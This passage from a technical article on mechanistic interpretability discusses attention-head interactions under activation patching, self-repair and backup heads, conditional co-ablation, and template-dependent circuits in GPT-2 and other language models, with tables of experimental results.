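The same change in z has a larger effect in the clean run because the curve is steeper there. The difference in steepness grows with the curvature and with the distance between the two starting points, which the bypass determines. Multiplying by the size of the head's own change gives the interaction, here 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version:

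interaction = δ_head · H · δ_bypass

Here δ_head and δ_bypass are the changes from corrupted to clean, and H is the Hessian (curvature) of the later layers, averaged over the region between the four runs. When the clean and corrupted prompts are similar, both changes are small, so the interaction is usually small too.

Patching six IOI heads part of the way to their corrupted values produced an interaction that grew roughly in proportion to how far they were moved. Curvature can also change as the intervention gets stronger. In DNABERT-2, halving the suppression of the two rows to a strength of 0.5 reduced their interaction from 2.01 to 0.05. With constant curvature, halving both changes would have left about a quarter of the interaction, or 0.50.

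Researchers use transformers compiled from hand-written programs, made with a tool called Tracr, as benchmarks because the correct circuit is known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such models. A circuit-finding method can therefore score well on those 99 models without being tested on cases where noising and denoising disagree.

### Which heads each direction misses

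Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by their mean effect in each direction and calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

| Model | Task and corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement, one word changed | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small | Gender bias | 0.603 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 0.513 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 |
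| GPT-2 medium | IOI, three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Greater-than | 0.10 |

Some of the disagreement may come from the many heads with effects near zero, but important heads also change rank. The next table shows mean effects in logits for 1,000 IOI pairs, using the corruption with three unrelated names.

| Head | Group | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
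| L9H6 | Name Mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L10H0 | Name Mover | +0.821 | +0.378 | −0.443 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| L5H9 | Induction | +0.006 | +0.380 | +0.374 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | +0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous Token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |

Noising understates how much the Name Mover Heads contribute. L9H6 has the second-largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but under noising it ranks 142nd and appears harmful. Self-repair partly explains this difference, because when one head is removed, other heads take over some of its work.

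All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads, which detect the repeated name, are in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 is under denoising, in 19th place. This is likely because "Mary" does not appear in the corrupted prompt. Restoring a Name Mover Head brings in a signal for "Mary" directly, but restoring an earlier head can only help later heads choose between names that are all irrelevant to the metric.

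L10H0 and L5H9 have nearly equal noising effects, 0.378 and 0.380, and each 95% interval is at least ten times as wide as the difference between them. But L10H0 copies the name to the output, while L5H9, five layers earlier, helps detect the repetition. Their denoising effects also differ, at 0.821 and 0.006, as do their interactions, at −0.443 and +0.374. With 50 pairs instead of 1,000, the intervals for the interactions would be about ±0.17 and ±0.13, still narrow enough to tell the two apart.

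### Interactions between pairs and groups

A head's interaction with the rest of the model does not show which other heads are involved, so Vaidvanathan and colleagues also noised heads in pairs. They tested every S-Inhibition Head with every Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Head. All 36 interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% interval excluded zero. The largest was between L8H6 and L5H5. Noising these heads separately lowered the result by 1.214 and 1.082 logits. Noising them together lowered it by about 1.79 logits, less than the sum of 2.30, as expected if L5H5 works partly through L8H6.

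L5H5 has a positive interaction with the rest of the model but a negative one with L8H6. These signs are easy to misread because both reflect the same dependence. L5H5 matters more when the rest of the model is clean, so it matters less once the researcher corrupts a head it relies on.

A positive pair interaction can mean that one head's harmful effect depends on the other head, rather than that the two compensate for each other. The S-Inhibition Heads have positive interactions with both Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the right answer. Noising the S-Inhibition Head L8H6 changes the effect of the Negative Name Mover Head L10H7 from −1.25 to −0.62, and the interaction is positive because this halves the harm. Interpreting the sign therefore requires looking at the single effects first.

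Two MLPs in the greater-than circuit seem to compensate for each other. Ablating MLP1 causes a loss of 0.374 logits and ablating MLP2 a loss of 0.517, but ablating both causes a loss of 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate losses. This interaction was similar (+0.194) when the researchers replaced the outputs with values from individual corrupted prompts instead of an average.

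For larger groups, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects, the pair interactions, the three-way interactions and so on. With three heads, the three-way part is:

three-way interaction = effect of ABC − (effects of AB, AC and BC) + (effects of A, B and C)

Interactions between heads can produce results that single-head scores would not predict. In GPT-2 small, noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result was not due to a few odd prompts.

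The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the difference. When the circuit is intact, noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so together they help. When the circuit is already noised, noising them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they push the output towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52. Whether these heads help therefore depends on the state of the circuit, so the researcher has to specify it.

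### A practical order of tests

For three tied heads, a researcher can run the following tests on each prompt pair, in addition to the clean and corrupted runs:

1. Compare the heads' layers. Heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output, which rules out a chain. This takes no runs.
2. Noise and denoise each head alone (6 runs). Large differences between the directions already suggest different roles.
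3. Noise and denoise each pair (6 runs), and compare the interactions with the patterns for gates and chains.
4. Noise and denoise all three together (2 runs). Anything left over after the single effects and pair interactions is a three-way interaction.
5. If two heads in different layers look like a chain, noise the earlier one while holding the later one at its clean output (1 run per suspected chain). If the effect disappears, the earlier head works only through the later one.

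The last test also detects a partial chain, in which B affects the output directly while A boosts or cancels B's signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish this from B working only through A. They recommend path patching, which lets a patch affect only one chosen later component.

Steps 2 to 4 take 14 patched runs per pair, about a tenth of the 144 needed to patch every head once. Like the gaps, the interactions need paired intervals and a correction for multiple comparisons. A joint effect also needs to be compared with the effects of random sets containing the same number of heads.

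With three heads, these tests cover every subset. For larger groups, testing singles, pairs and the whole group remains affordable long after testing every subset has become impossible:

| Heads | Singles, pairs and whole group, both directions | All subsets, both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 62 |
| 10 | 112 | 2,046 |
| 26 | 704 | 134 million |
| 144 | 20,882 | about 4 × 10⁴³ |

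Each additional head doubles the number of subsets to test. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads, counting the empty one, on 30 prompts with five random seeds. The tests took 21 minutes on one CPU. At the same speed, 20 heads would take 15 days, and all 26 heads of the circuit would take over two and a half years.

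The results agree with the chain between the Induction and S-Inhibition Heads. Pairs with one head of each type restored much more together than separately in at least some contexts, and showed almost no sign of replacing each other. The evidence about heads with the same function is less clear. According to the paper, two Name Mover Heads mostly replace each other, as do two S-Inhibition Heads. But in its ten-head results, the average score for cooperation is higher than the one for replacement in both groups (0.272 against 0.165 for Name Mover pairs, and 0.200 against 0.039 for S-Inhibition pairs).

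Those scores are also hard to compare with an ordinary pair interaction, because each one is the largest value over 256 combinations of the other eight heads. Noise will tend to inflate that maximum, much as it inflates the score of a top-ranked head.

Testing only pairs can miss effects that depend on three or more heads together. Aghilar and colleagues use a function of three binary inputs that returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If the missing inputs take random values, one or two known inputs give no information about the output, but all three determine it. The scores for single inputs and pairs are then all zero when measured by restoring inputs, so patching the whole group is worth two extra runs.

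Sampling is an alternative for larger groups. *ProxySPEX* (2025) ablates random subsets of heads, fits a decision-tree model to the results, and extracts the interactions from that model. When applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three layers at a time, it was more accurate at choosing which heads to keep than a method that assumed separate contributions. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more prominent in deeper layers, so the effects of heads that compute independently can still interact later.

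This method works best when interactions among many heads come with interactions among smaller groups of those heads, so it could miss a case like the odd-number function. The Llama experiment also measured accuracy, which can itself create interactions. If a prompt needs 1 extra logit to become correct and two heads add 0.6 each, neither head changes the accuracy alone but both together do, so they look like an AND gate even though their contributions in logits simply add.

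*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that you can find which heads depend on one known group by removing the whole group and then retesting each remaining head, which takes fewer runs than testing all the pairs.

### Should researchers try to remove the interaction?

Subtracting the interaction and ranking heads by what remains gives the denoising ranking, which leaves out eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that the interaction is useful information that researchers should report. They compare it with a medical study in which drinking alcohol was associated with more *H. pylori* infection in younger people and less in older people. Averaging over age would hide this reversal, which is the most important part of the result.

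Their IOI results support this view: interaction with the rest of the model is negative for the Name Mover Heads and positive for the S-Inhibition Heads and the heads that feed them. The sign therefore separates groups that a single ranking mixes together. It is less informative about the exact relationship between heads. For example, the Negative Name Mover Heads also have positive interactions with the rest of the model, but their pair interactions with the S-Inhibition Heads have the opposite sign to those between the Induction Heads and the S-Inhibition Heads.

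The values were also easier to interpret because earlier researchers had worked out what the heads do. Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn that when functions are spread across many components, an interaction may mix several relationships and have no simple meaning.

The interaction also depends on the corruption. When the corruption swaps the names instead of replacing them with unrelated ones, the interaction almost disappears on IOI, and all four Induction Heads drop out of the top 26 under noising. A paper reporting that A and B are tied should therefore give the results for both patching directions, the joint effect and the corruption, so that readers can see which kind of tie it is.

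## Finding heads whose importance is hidden by self-repair

In GPT-2 small, the three Name Mover Heads add about 2.52 to the logit difference on IOI prompts by writing directly to the output, an average of 0.84 each. The eight Backup Name Mover Heads add 0.57, an average of 0.07 each. When Gong and colleagues ablated these heads one at a time, the logit difference fell by an average of only 0.10 for a Name Mover Head and 0.05 for a backup. Ablation therefore makes a typical Name Mover Head look about twice as important as a typical backup, even though its direct contribution is twelve times as large.

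In self-repair, when one head stops contributing, other parts of the model change their outputs and make up for much of the loss. This can make two heads look about equally important when they aren't. Suppose that head A contributes 0.60 and the rest of the model makes up 0.40 when A is removed, while head B contributes 0.18 and nothing replaces it. Ablation gives scores of 0.20 for A and 0.18 for B. Adding more prompts makes those scores more precise but doesn't remove the effect of self-repair.

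### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any Name Mover Heads. They mean-ablated the three they had found all at once, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then measured each remaining head's direct effect on the output and labelled eight of them Backup Name Mover Heads.

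Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by taking those that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave like Name Mover Heads. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and L11H2 favors the wrong name. The knockout also changed the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally lower the right answer's score. One lowered it less, and the other, L10H7, began to raise it.

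In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation after ablating whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, on factual prompts. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then tested single heads on ordinary text. For each head and token, they measured two things:

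- the head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later components
- the change in that logit when they replaced the head's output with one from an unrelated text (resample ablation).

Ablating a head in the last few layers with a direct effect of 0.5 should lower the logit by about 0.5 if nothing compensates. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

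Researchers have found self-repair in many later-layer heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. It was usually partial, so ablation still did some damage on average. Even for the same head, self-repair varied greatly between tokens, from almost none to overcorrection, where the model did better without the head. For some heads, such as L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the damage from ablation.

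Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it sounds. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error doesn't stop them from being identified as important. They expect mistakes mainly for borderline components. Heads with nearly equal effects are easier to misrank, because a modest difference in how much the model compensates for each can reverse their order.

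### Two mechanisms

Some of the repair comes from LayerNorm, the step that divides the residual stream by a scaling factor proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing else after it, Rushing and Nanda derive:

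change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Here S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after ablation. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect.

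How often the LayerNorm scaling factor shrank depended on the type of ablation. For L11H2 in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the factor shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, LayerNorm made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because the ratios are so unstable.

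That figure is for a single token's logit. The logit difference is much smaller, so the same rescaling changes it less. If the logit difference is 2.5, a 2% change in scale restores only 0.05. LayerNorm should therefore hide less of a head's effect in a typical IOI experiment than in Rushing and Nanda's, which is another reason to prefer the logit difference.

The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Some later components partly cancel what earlier ones write, which Rushing and Nanda call erasure, and the repair comes from losing this cancellation when the earlier component is ablated. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0.

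A few neurons often account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of L30H8 in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved vary with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of tokens. This variation may partly explain why self-repair is so uneven, and it makes a fixed list of neurons impractical for correcting for self-repair.

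Self-repair can involve both backup heads and reduced opposition from other heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. These heads fetch information from earlier in the text. The backup heads' contribution grew, while heads that suppress the predicted token lost almost all of their suppressive effect.

The IOI results show the same mixture. When Gong and colleagues removed the three Name Mover Heads, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the Negative Name Mover Heads, rose from −0.77 to +0.39. So the other heads provided slightly more of the recovery than the backups did (1.16 against 1.11).

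### Does removal switch anything on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a "backup" component already opposes the main one in the intact model, in proportion to the strength of the main signal. They argue that ablation only weakens that signal, rather than switching on a component that was waiting for the main one to fail.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the difference between the "true" and "false" logits. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons gradually and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right answer. A switch would give a flat line followed by a jump. They found roughly straight lines:

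contribution = baseline + slope × dose

The dose is +1 when the core neuron has its normal value, 0 when it is halfway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 when it has its value for the opposite answer. Of the 81 components, 52 had a clearly negative slope, meaning they helped more as the core signal weakened. Another 16 had a positive slope, and the remaining 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well, but the relationship could still curve gently.

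On this scale, an ordinary ablation method can apply very different doses to different pairs of statements. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to 0 is a dose of −2, which pushes it well past its value on the false statement. If the two values are 3 and 2.8, the same zero ablation is a dose of −29. In both cases the ablation reverses the signal instead of removing it, but by very different amounts. This could account for some of the variation in self-repair between prompts.

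Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to IOI in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence against a switch in those seven, but it leaves three heads unexplained, and most of the detailed work was on a single true-or-false task. The distinction matters little in practice for ranking heads, because ablation understates the main head whether the compensation switches on or is proportional from the start.

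### Conditional co-ablation

To find backups, a researcher can remove the main heads and look for others that have become more important. Wang and colleagues did roughly this by hand. Gong and colleagues turned it into a procedure called conditional co-ablation:

1. Choose a primary set, such as the three Name Mover Heads.
2. With the primary set in place, ablate each of the other heads in turn and measure the size of its effect.
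3. Remove the whole primary set and record the output as a new reference.
4. Ablate each of the other heads again, now with the primary set missing, and measure the size of its effect relative to the new reference.
5. Subtract the first size from the second and rank heads by the growth.

For GPT-2 small, this takes 283 runs per prompt, plus the clean run. Scoring the whole model on 48 prompts took about six seconds on a GPU.

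The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the whole vocabulary, instead of just two names, with each token weighted by its probability in the clean run. If ablating a head lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.5 by 1 and changes no other logit, the size is 0.25. If it lowers every logit by 1, the size is zero, because the model's predictions stay the same.

The subtraction in step 5 is essential. A head whose effect has size 0.30 both before and after the removal is important but is not a backup, and its growth is zero. A head whose effect grows from 0.01 to 0.09 is smaller in both conditions but has a growth of 0.08.

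#### Why the intact model is not enough

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to the usual scores. Their example amounts to a model with this output:

output = q + (1 − q) × b

The primary set supplies q, which is 1 when the set is present and 0 when it is removed. The backup's activation, b, is 1. A third component, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not affect the output.

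In the intact model, q is 1 and the output is 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The same is true of the useless component, n, so any score calculated only from a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect must give both components the same value. After the primary set is ablated, the output equals b, and ablating the backup as well destroys the output.

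The proof doesn't cover scores that use other information from the intact model. For example, Gong and colleagues found that the documented backups tend to produce large outputs on the same prompts as the Name Mover Heads, and that the backups attend to the right name. Both patterns identify the backups well without removing any heads, but the first requires knowing which heads are primary, and the second requires knowing what those primary heads do.

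#### How well it works on IOI

Removing the three Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of only 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well raised the loss to 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from summing the eleven single-head effects. With the Name Mover Heads removed, holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, so the backups' response also had a causal effect.

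Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score, intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the Name Mover Heads, without subtraction | 0.758 |
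| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in the best gradient-based score | 0.938 |

The last two rows suggest that the before-and-after comparison matters much more than how the effect is measured, so a gradient-based version could serve as a quick first pass in a large model.

Even with an ROC-AUC of 0.941, the top of the list includes many heads not documented as backups, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are. On average, about eight of these other heads rank above each documented backup. The top eight heads included four documented backups, and the top twenty included about six. Some of the other heads may also be backups that Wang and colleagues left out, since their cutoff was arbitrary.

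The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Mover Heads in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in output. Removing these sets instead of the Name Mover Heads gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Disturbing the model by a similar amount is therefore not enough to reveal the backups.

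The method doesn't identify the primary set, so the researcher has to supply it. Leaving heads out of the set seems to do less harm than including unrelated ones. Using only one of the three Name Mover Heads still gave a score of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set reduced it to 0.74. When A and B nearly tie, it therefore makes sense to start by removing A alone, then B alone, instead of guessing at a larger group.

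The evidence outside this circuit is weaker, so the large advantage on IOI may not carry over to other tasks. Across twelve tests with other prompts and other groups of heads in GPT-2 small, growth agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also removed the main induction heads from eight other models, followed by the ten heads with the most growth. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads. Averaged over model families, it did 6.70 times as much damage as removing the random heads, but heads chosen by a gradient-based score on the intact model did slightly better, at 6.86 times.

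### Which backups respond?

In June 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the eight documented backup heads one by one. They noised each head first with the three Name Mover Heads intact, then with all three noised as well. The table shows the drop in logit difference, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs. The third column is calculated from the other two.

| Head | Name Mover Heads present | Name Mover Heads removed | Change |
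|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10* | +0.113 | +0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H1* | +0.110 | +0.127 | +0.017 |
| L9H0* | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H6* | +0.177 | +0.274 | +0.097 |
| L9H7 | +0.336 | +0.364 | +0.028 |
| L11H9 | +0.045 | +0.111 | +0.066 |
| L10H2 | +0.052 | +0.312 | +0.260 |
| L11H2 | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.596 |

The asterisks mark the four heads that behave like Name Mover Heads. Three of them have about the same effect whether or not the Name Mover Heads are present, although their similar behaviour makes them the natural candidates to take over. L10H2 copies both names, and its effect rises from +0.05 to +0.31. The largest change is in L11H2, which pushes the intact model towards the wrong name but becomes helpful when the Name Mover Heads are absent.

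Both papers find that the backups respond on average, even though the table seems to contradict Gong and colleagues. Gong and colleagues also measured the backups' effect on the logit difference, which rose from 0.046 to 0.102 per head when they removed the Name Mover Heads. In the table, the average rises from 0.056 to 0.189, but L11H2 and L10H2 account for about 80% of the total change. A high ROC-AUC is consistent with this uneven response because it doesn't require every backup to respond strongly.

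Some disagreement over individual heads probably remains, because the studies defined and measured a response differently.

| Study | What replaced the removed heads | What identified a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average over prompts with three unrelated names | A large direct effect after the removal |
| Gong and colleagues | Zero | Growth in the effect on all logits |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Value from one prompt with three unrelated names | Growth in the total effect on the logit difference |

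The original labels are one source of confusion. Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the knockout, so a minor head with a steady effect could qualify without responding to the knockout. But this can't fully explain the confusion, because Gong and colleagues got a ROC-AUC of 0.971 when they ranked heads by the growth in their direct contribution to the logit difference. For most of the eight heads, that contribution must have grown.

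A head's direct contribution can grow while its total effect stays the same, if a later component cancels the increase. L10H10 and L10H1 are in layer 10, and L11H10, a Negative Name Mover Head, is in layer 11. If L11H10 counteracts their output more strongly as that output grows, ablating either one would have no larger effect than before. This would fit both sets of results, but neither paper tests it for these heads.

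The output metric could explain a lot. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect measured by conditional co-ablation is on the logit difference between the two names. A head that starts to raise both names' logits equally would grow strongly under that method but not in the logit difference, because it would back up the model's ability to produce a name but not its ability to choose the right one.

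The type of ablation seems less important. Gong and colleagues repeated their test with mean, resample and random replacements, and the ROC-AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.98. However, their replacement values came from ordinary IOI prompts, in which one name is repeated. The other two studies took theirs from prompts with three different names, which also removes the information that a name occurred twice. No one has yet tried conditional co-ablation with replacement values from three-name prompts.

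A direct comparison would test the eight heads with all three replacements, with and without the Name Mover Heads. This would take only about 50 runs per prompt and provide all three measures. Until someone does this, L10H2 and L10H6 have the best support as backups on IOI. L10H2 rises clearly in the head-by-head test, and L10H6 rises in both papers, with its direct contribution going from 0.07 to 0.21 in Gong and colleagues' experiment. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 may be better described as minor Name Mover Heads.

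The first check for the invented heads A and B uses only the clean run. It compares each head's direct contribution to the logit difference with how much the logit difference falls when that head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.60 directly but ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.20, the model is probably repairing the loss. This check works only for heads that affect the output directly, because an earlier head that acts through others may have almost no direct contribution. The next step is to ablate A and remeasure every other head's effect on the logit difference, then do the same for B. If several heads' effects grow without A and none grow without B, the tie between A and B reflects how easily the model can replace A, and A may well contribute more than B in the intact model.

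## Explaining why similar prompts give different patterns

An earlier noise-free example showed that averaging over two templates can create a near-tie. For a more realistic version, suppose the 50 invented prompts come from two templates, 25 from each. Head A has a mean effect of 0.28 on the first template and 0.12 on the second. Head B has a mean effect of 0.10 on the first and 0.26 on the second. Within each template, the two heads' effects vary independently of each other, each with a standard deviation of 0.06.

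| Prompts | Effect of A | Effect of B | Gap (A − B) | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.017 |
| Template 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.017 |
| All 50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.026 |

The overall means and standard deviations again match those in the original near-tie, but A has the larger effect on about 98% of prompts from the first template, and B has the larger effect on about 95% of prompts from the second.

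Which head ranks first overall also depends on the mix of templates. With 22 prompts from the first template and 28 from the second, the gap is almost zero, and with 20 and 30, B leads by 0.012. The number of prompts per template is usually arbitrary, so the overall order can be too.

### Looking for a hidden split

A researcher can check for this with the patching results already saved:

1. Plot one point per prompt, with A's effect on one axis and B's on the other, and colour the points by template. A single cloud around the diagonal suggests a real near-tie. Two clouds on opposite sides of the diagonal suggest a tie created by averaging.
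2. Split the variance of the A − B differences into a part within templates and a part between them. Here the parts are 0.0072 and 0.0256, so 78% of the variance lies between templates.
3. Calculate the gap and its interval for each template, with a correction for the number of templates. A reversal needs one interval entirely above zero and another entirely below it.
4. Repeat this for other groupings chosen in advance, such as sentence length or the order of the names.

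Step 2 uses the differences between the two heads' effects because a template can change both effects without changing which is larger. If A's effects were 0.27 and 0.13 on the two templates and B's were 0.24 and 0.12, both heads' effects would vary a lot between templates, but A's would be larger on both.

If no known grouping explains the variation, a clustering algorithm can find a candidate, but it will also find groups in pure noise. For example, sorting the 50 prompts from the original near-tie, which has no templates, into two halves by A − B gives an average gap of about 0.13 in one half and −0.09 in the other, each with a standard error of about 0.017. This split looks almost as convincing as the real one in the table, even though the halves differ only by chance.

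Clusters are worth reporting only if they predict something about new prompts. The researcher needs a rule that assigns each new prompt to a cluster without using the A − B gap, for example by its wording. If A still leads on the new prompts in one cluster and B on those in the other, the split is probably real.

### Evidence that different prompts use different mechanisms

On the IOI task, an obvious way to group prompts is by the order of the names. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" puts the repeated name first, while other templates put it second. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits formed clear clusters. In GPT-2 small, the circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller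 changes in wording.

Their method, ACC++, explains why a head attends where it does. It splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components, each along one of the directions the head reads. It then removes the most influential contributions until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. These are the signals that caused the attention, and the method traces them back through the model in the same way. Because ACC++ needs no corrupted prompts, the clusters can't come from a corruption that suits one template better than another.

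Heads received systematically different signals across clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. Similarly, when they translated the task, prompts in different languages shared many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to a language. A ranking of heads can therefore stay the same across prompts even when the heads respond to different information.

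Wu and colleagues scored connections to find circuits, and found that the circuits depended on the template. They report this for the two groups of subject-verb agreement templates described earlier, and also for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small. The IOI result in GPT-2 small is harder to interpret because even circuits with 6,000 connections, about 20% of the total, missed their target for reproducing the model's behaviour.

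#### A less noisy scoring method

An unstable scoring method could make identical circuits look different. The standard method, EAP-IG, averages the slope of the metric over small steps from the corrupted to the clean input, then multiplies the average by the total change in an activation. The result can be wrong if the activation changes most when the slope is small.

Wu and colleagues propose CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), which multiplies each step's slope by the change during that step and adds up the products. The table shows an example from their proof.

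| Step | Change in activation | Slope | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The products add up to 2/3, which is exactly how much this activation changes the output. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second activation in the example changes the output by 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the two activations in the wrong order, and CEAP ranks them correctly. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which doesn't affect the order.)

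This guarantee applies to outputs that are a sum of separate branches, so it doesn't cover every interaction inside a transformer. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's when the researchers redrew the prompts, but they didn't consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better. Here, CEAP mainly helps by making noise a less likely explanation for the two groups of subject-verb agreement templates.

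Wu and colleagues also tried models trained to use few connections, which might have forced different templates to share a circuit. Overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the increase isn't good evidence that the models had merged their template circuits.

#### One circuit can contain two mechanisms

A circuit that works well on a whole dataset may still combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition, and the other was entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the clean-corrupted gap it recovers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

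| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit failed on entity-binding prompts and the entity-binding circuit failed on addition prompts, but the mixed circuit worked on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The researchers could not have told from its high faithfulness that they had mixed two tasks.

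They then looked for the same problem within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. For example, they compared IOI prompts about two people with prompts about three, and prompts that used names with prompts that used single letters. For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if, on another variant, it did worse than that variant's own circuit by more than a margin estimated with the bootstrap. The table combines the results for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

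| Task | Transfer in both directions | One direction only | Neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, which is why the paper reports complete transfer in fewer than half of them. When each direction is counted separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. These totals mostly describe entity binding, which supplies 101 of the pairs.

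One-way transfer could occur because one variant's circuit includes everything the other needs, or because the two mechanisms partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are much better evidence of different mechanisms. Four of them are from IOI, though some of the IOI variants differ by more than a light rewording.

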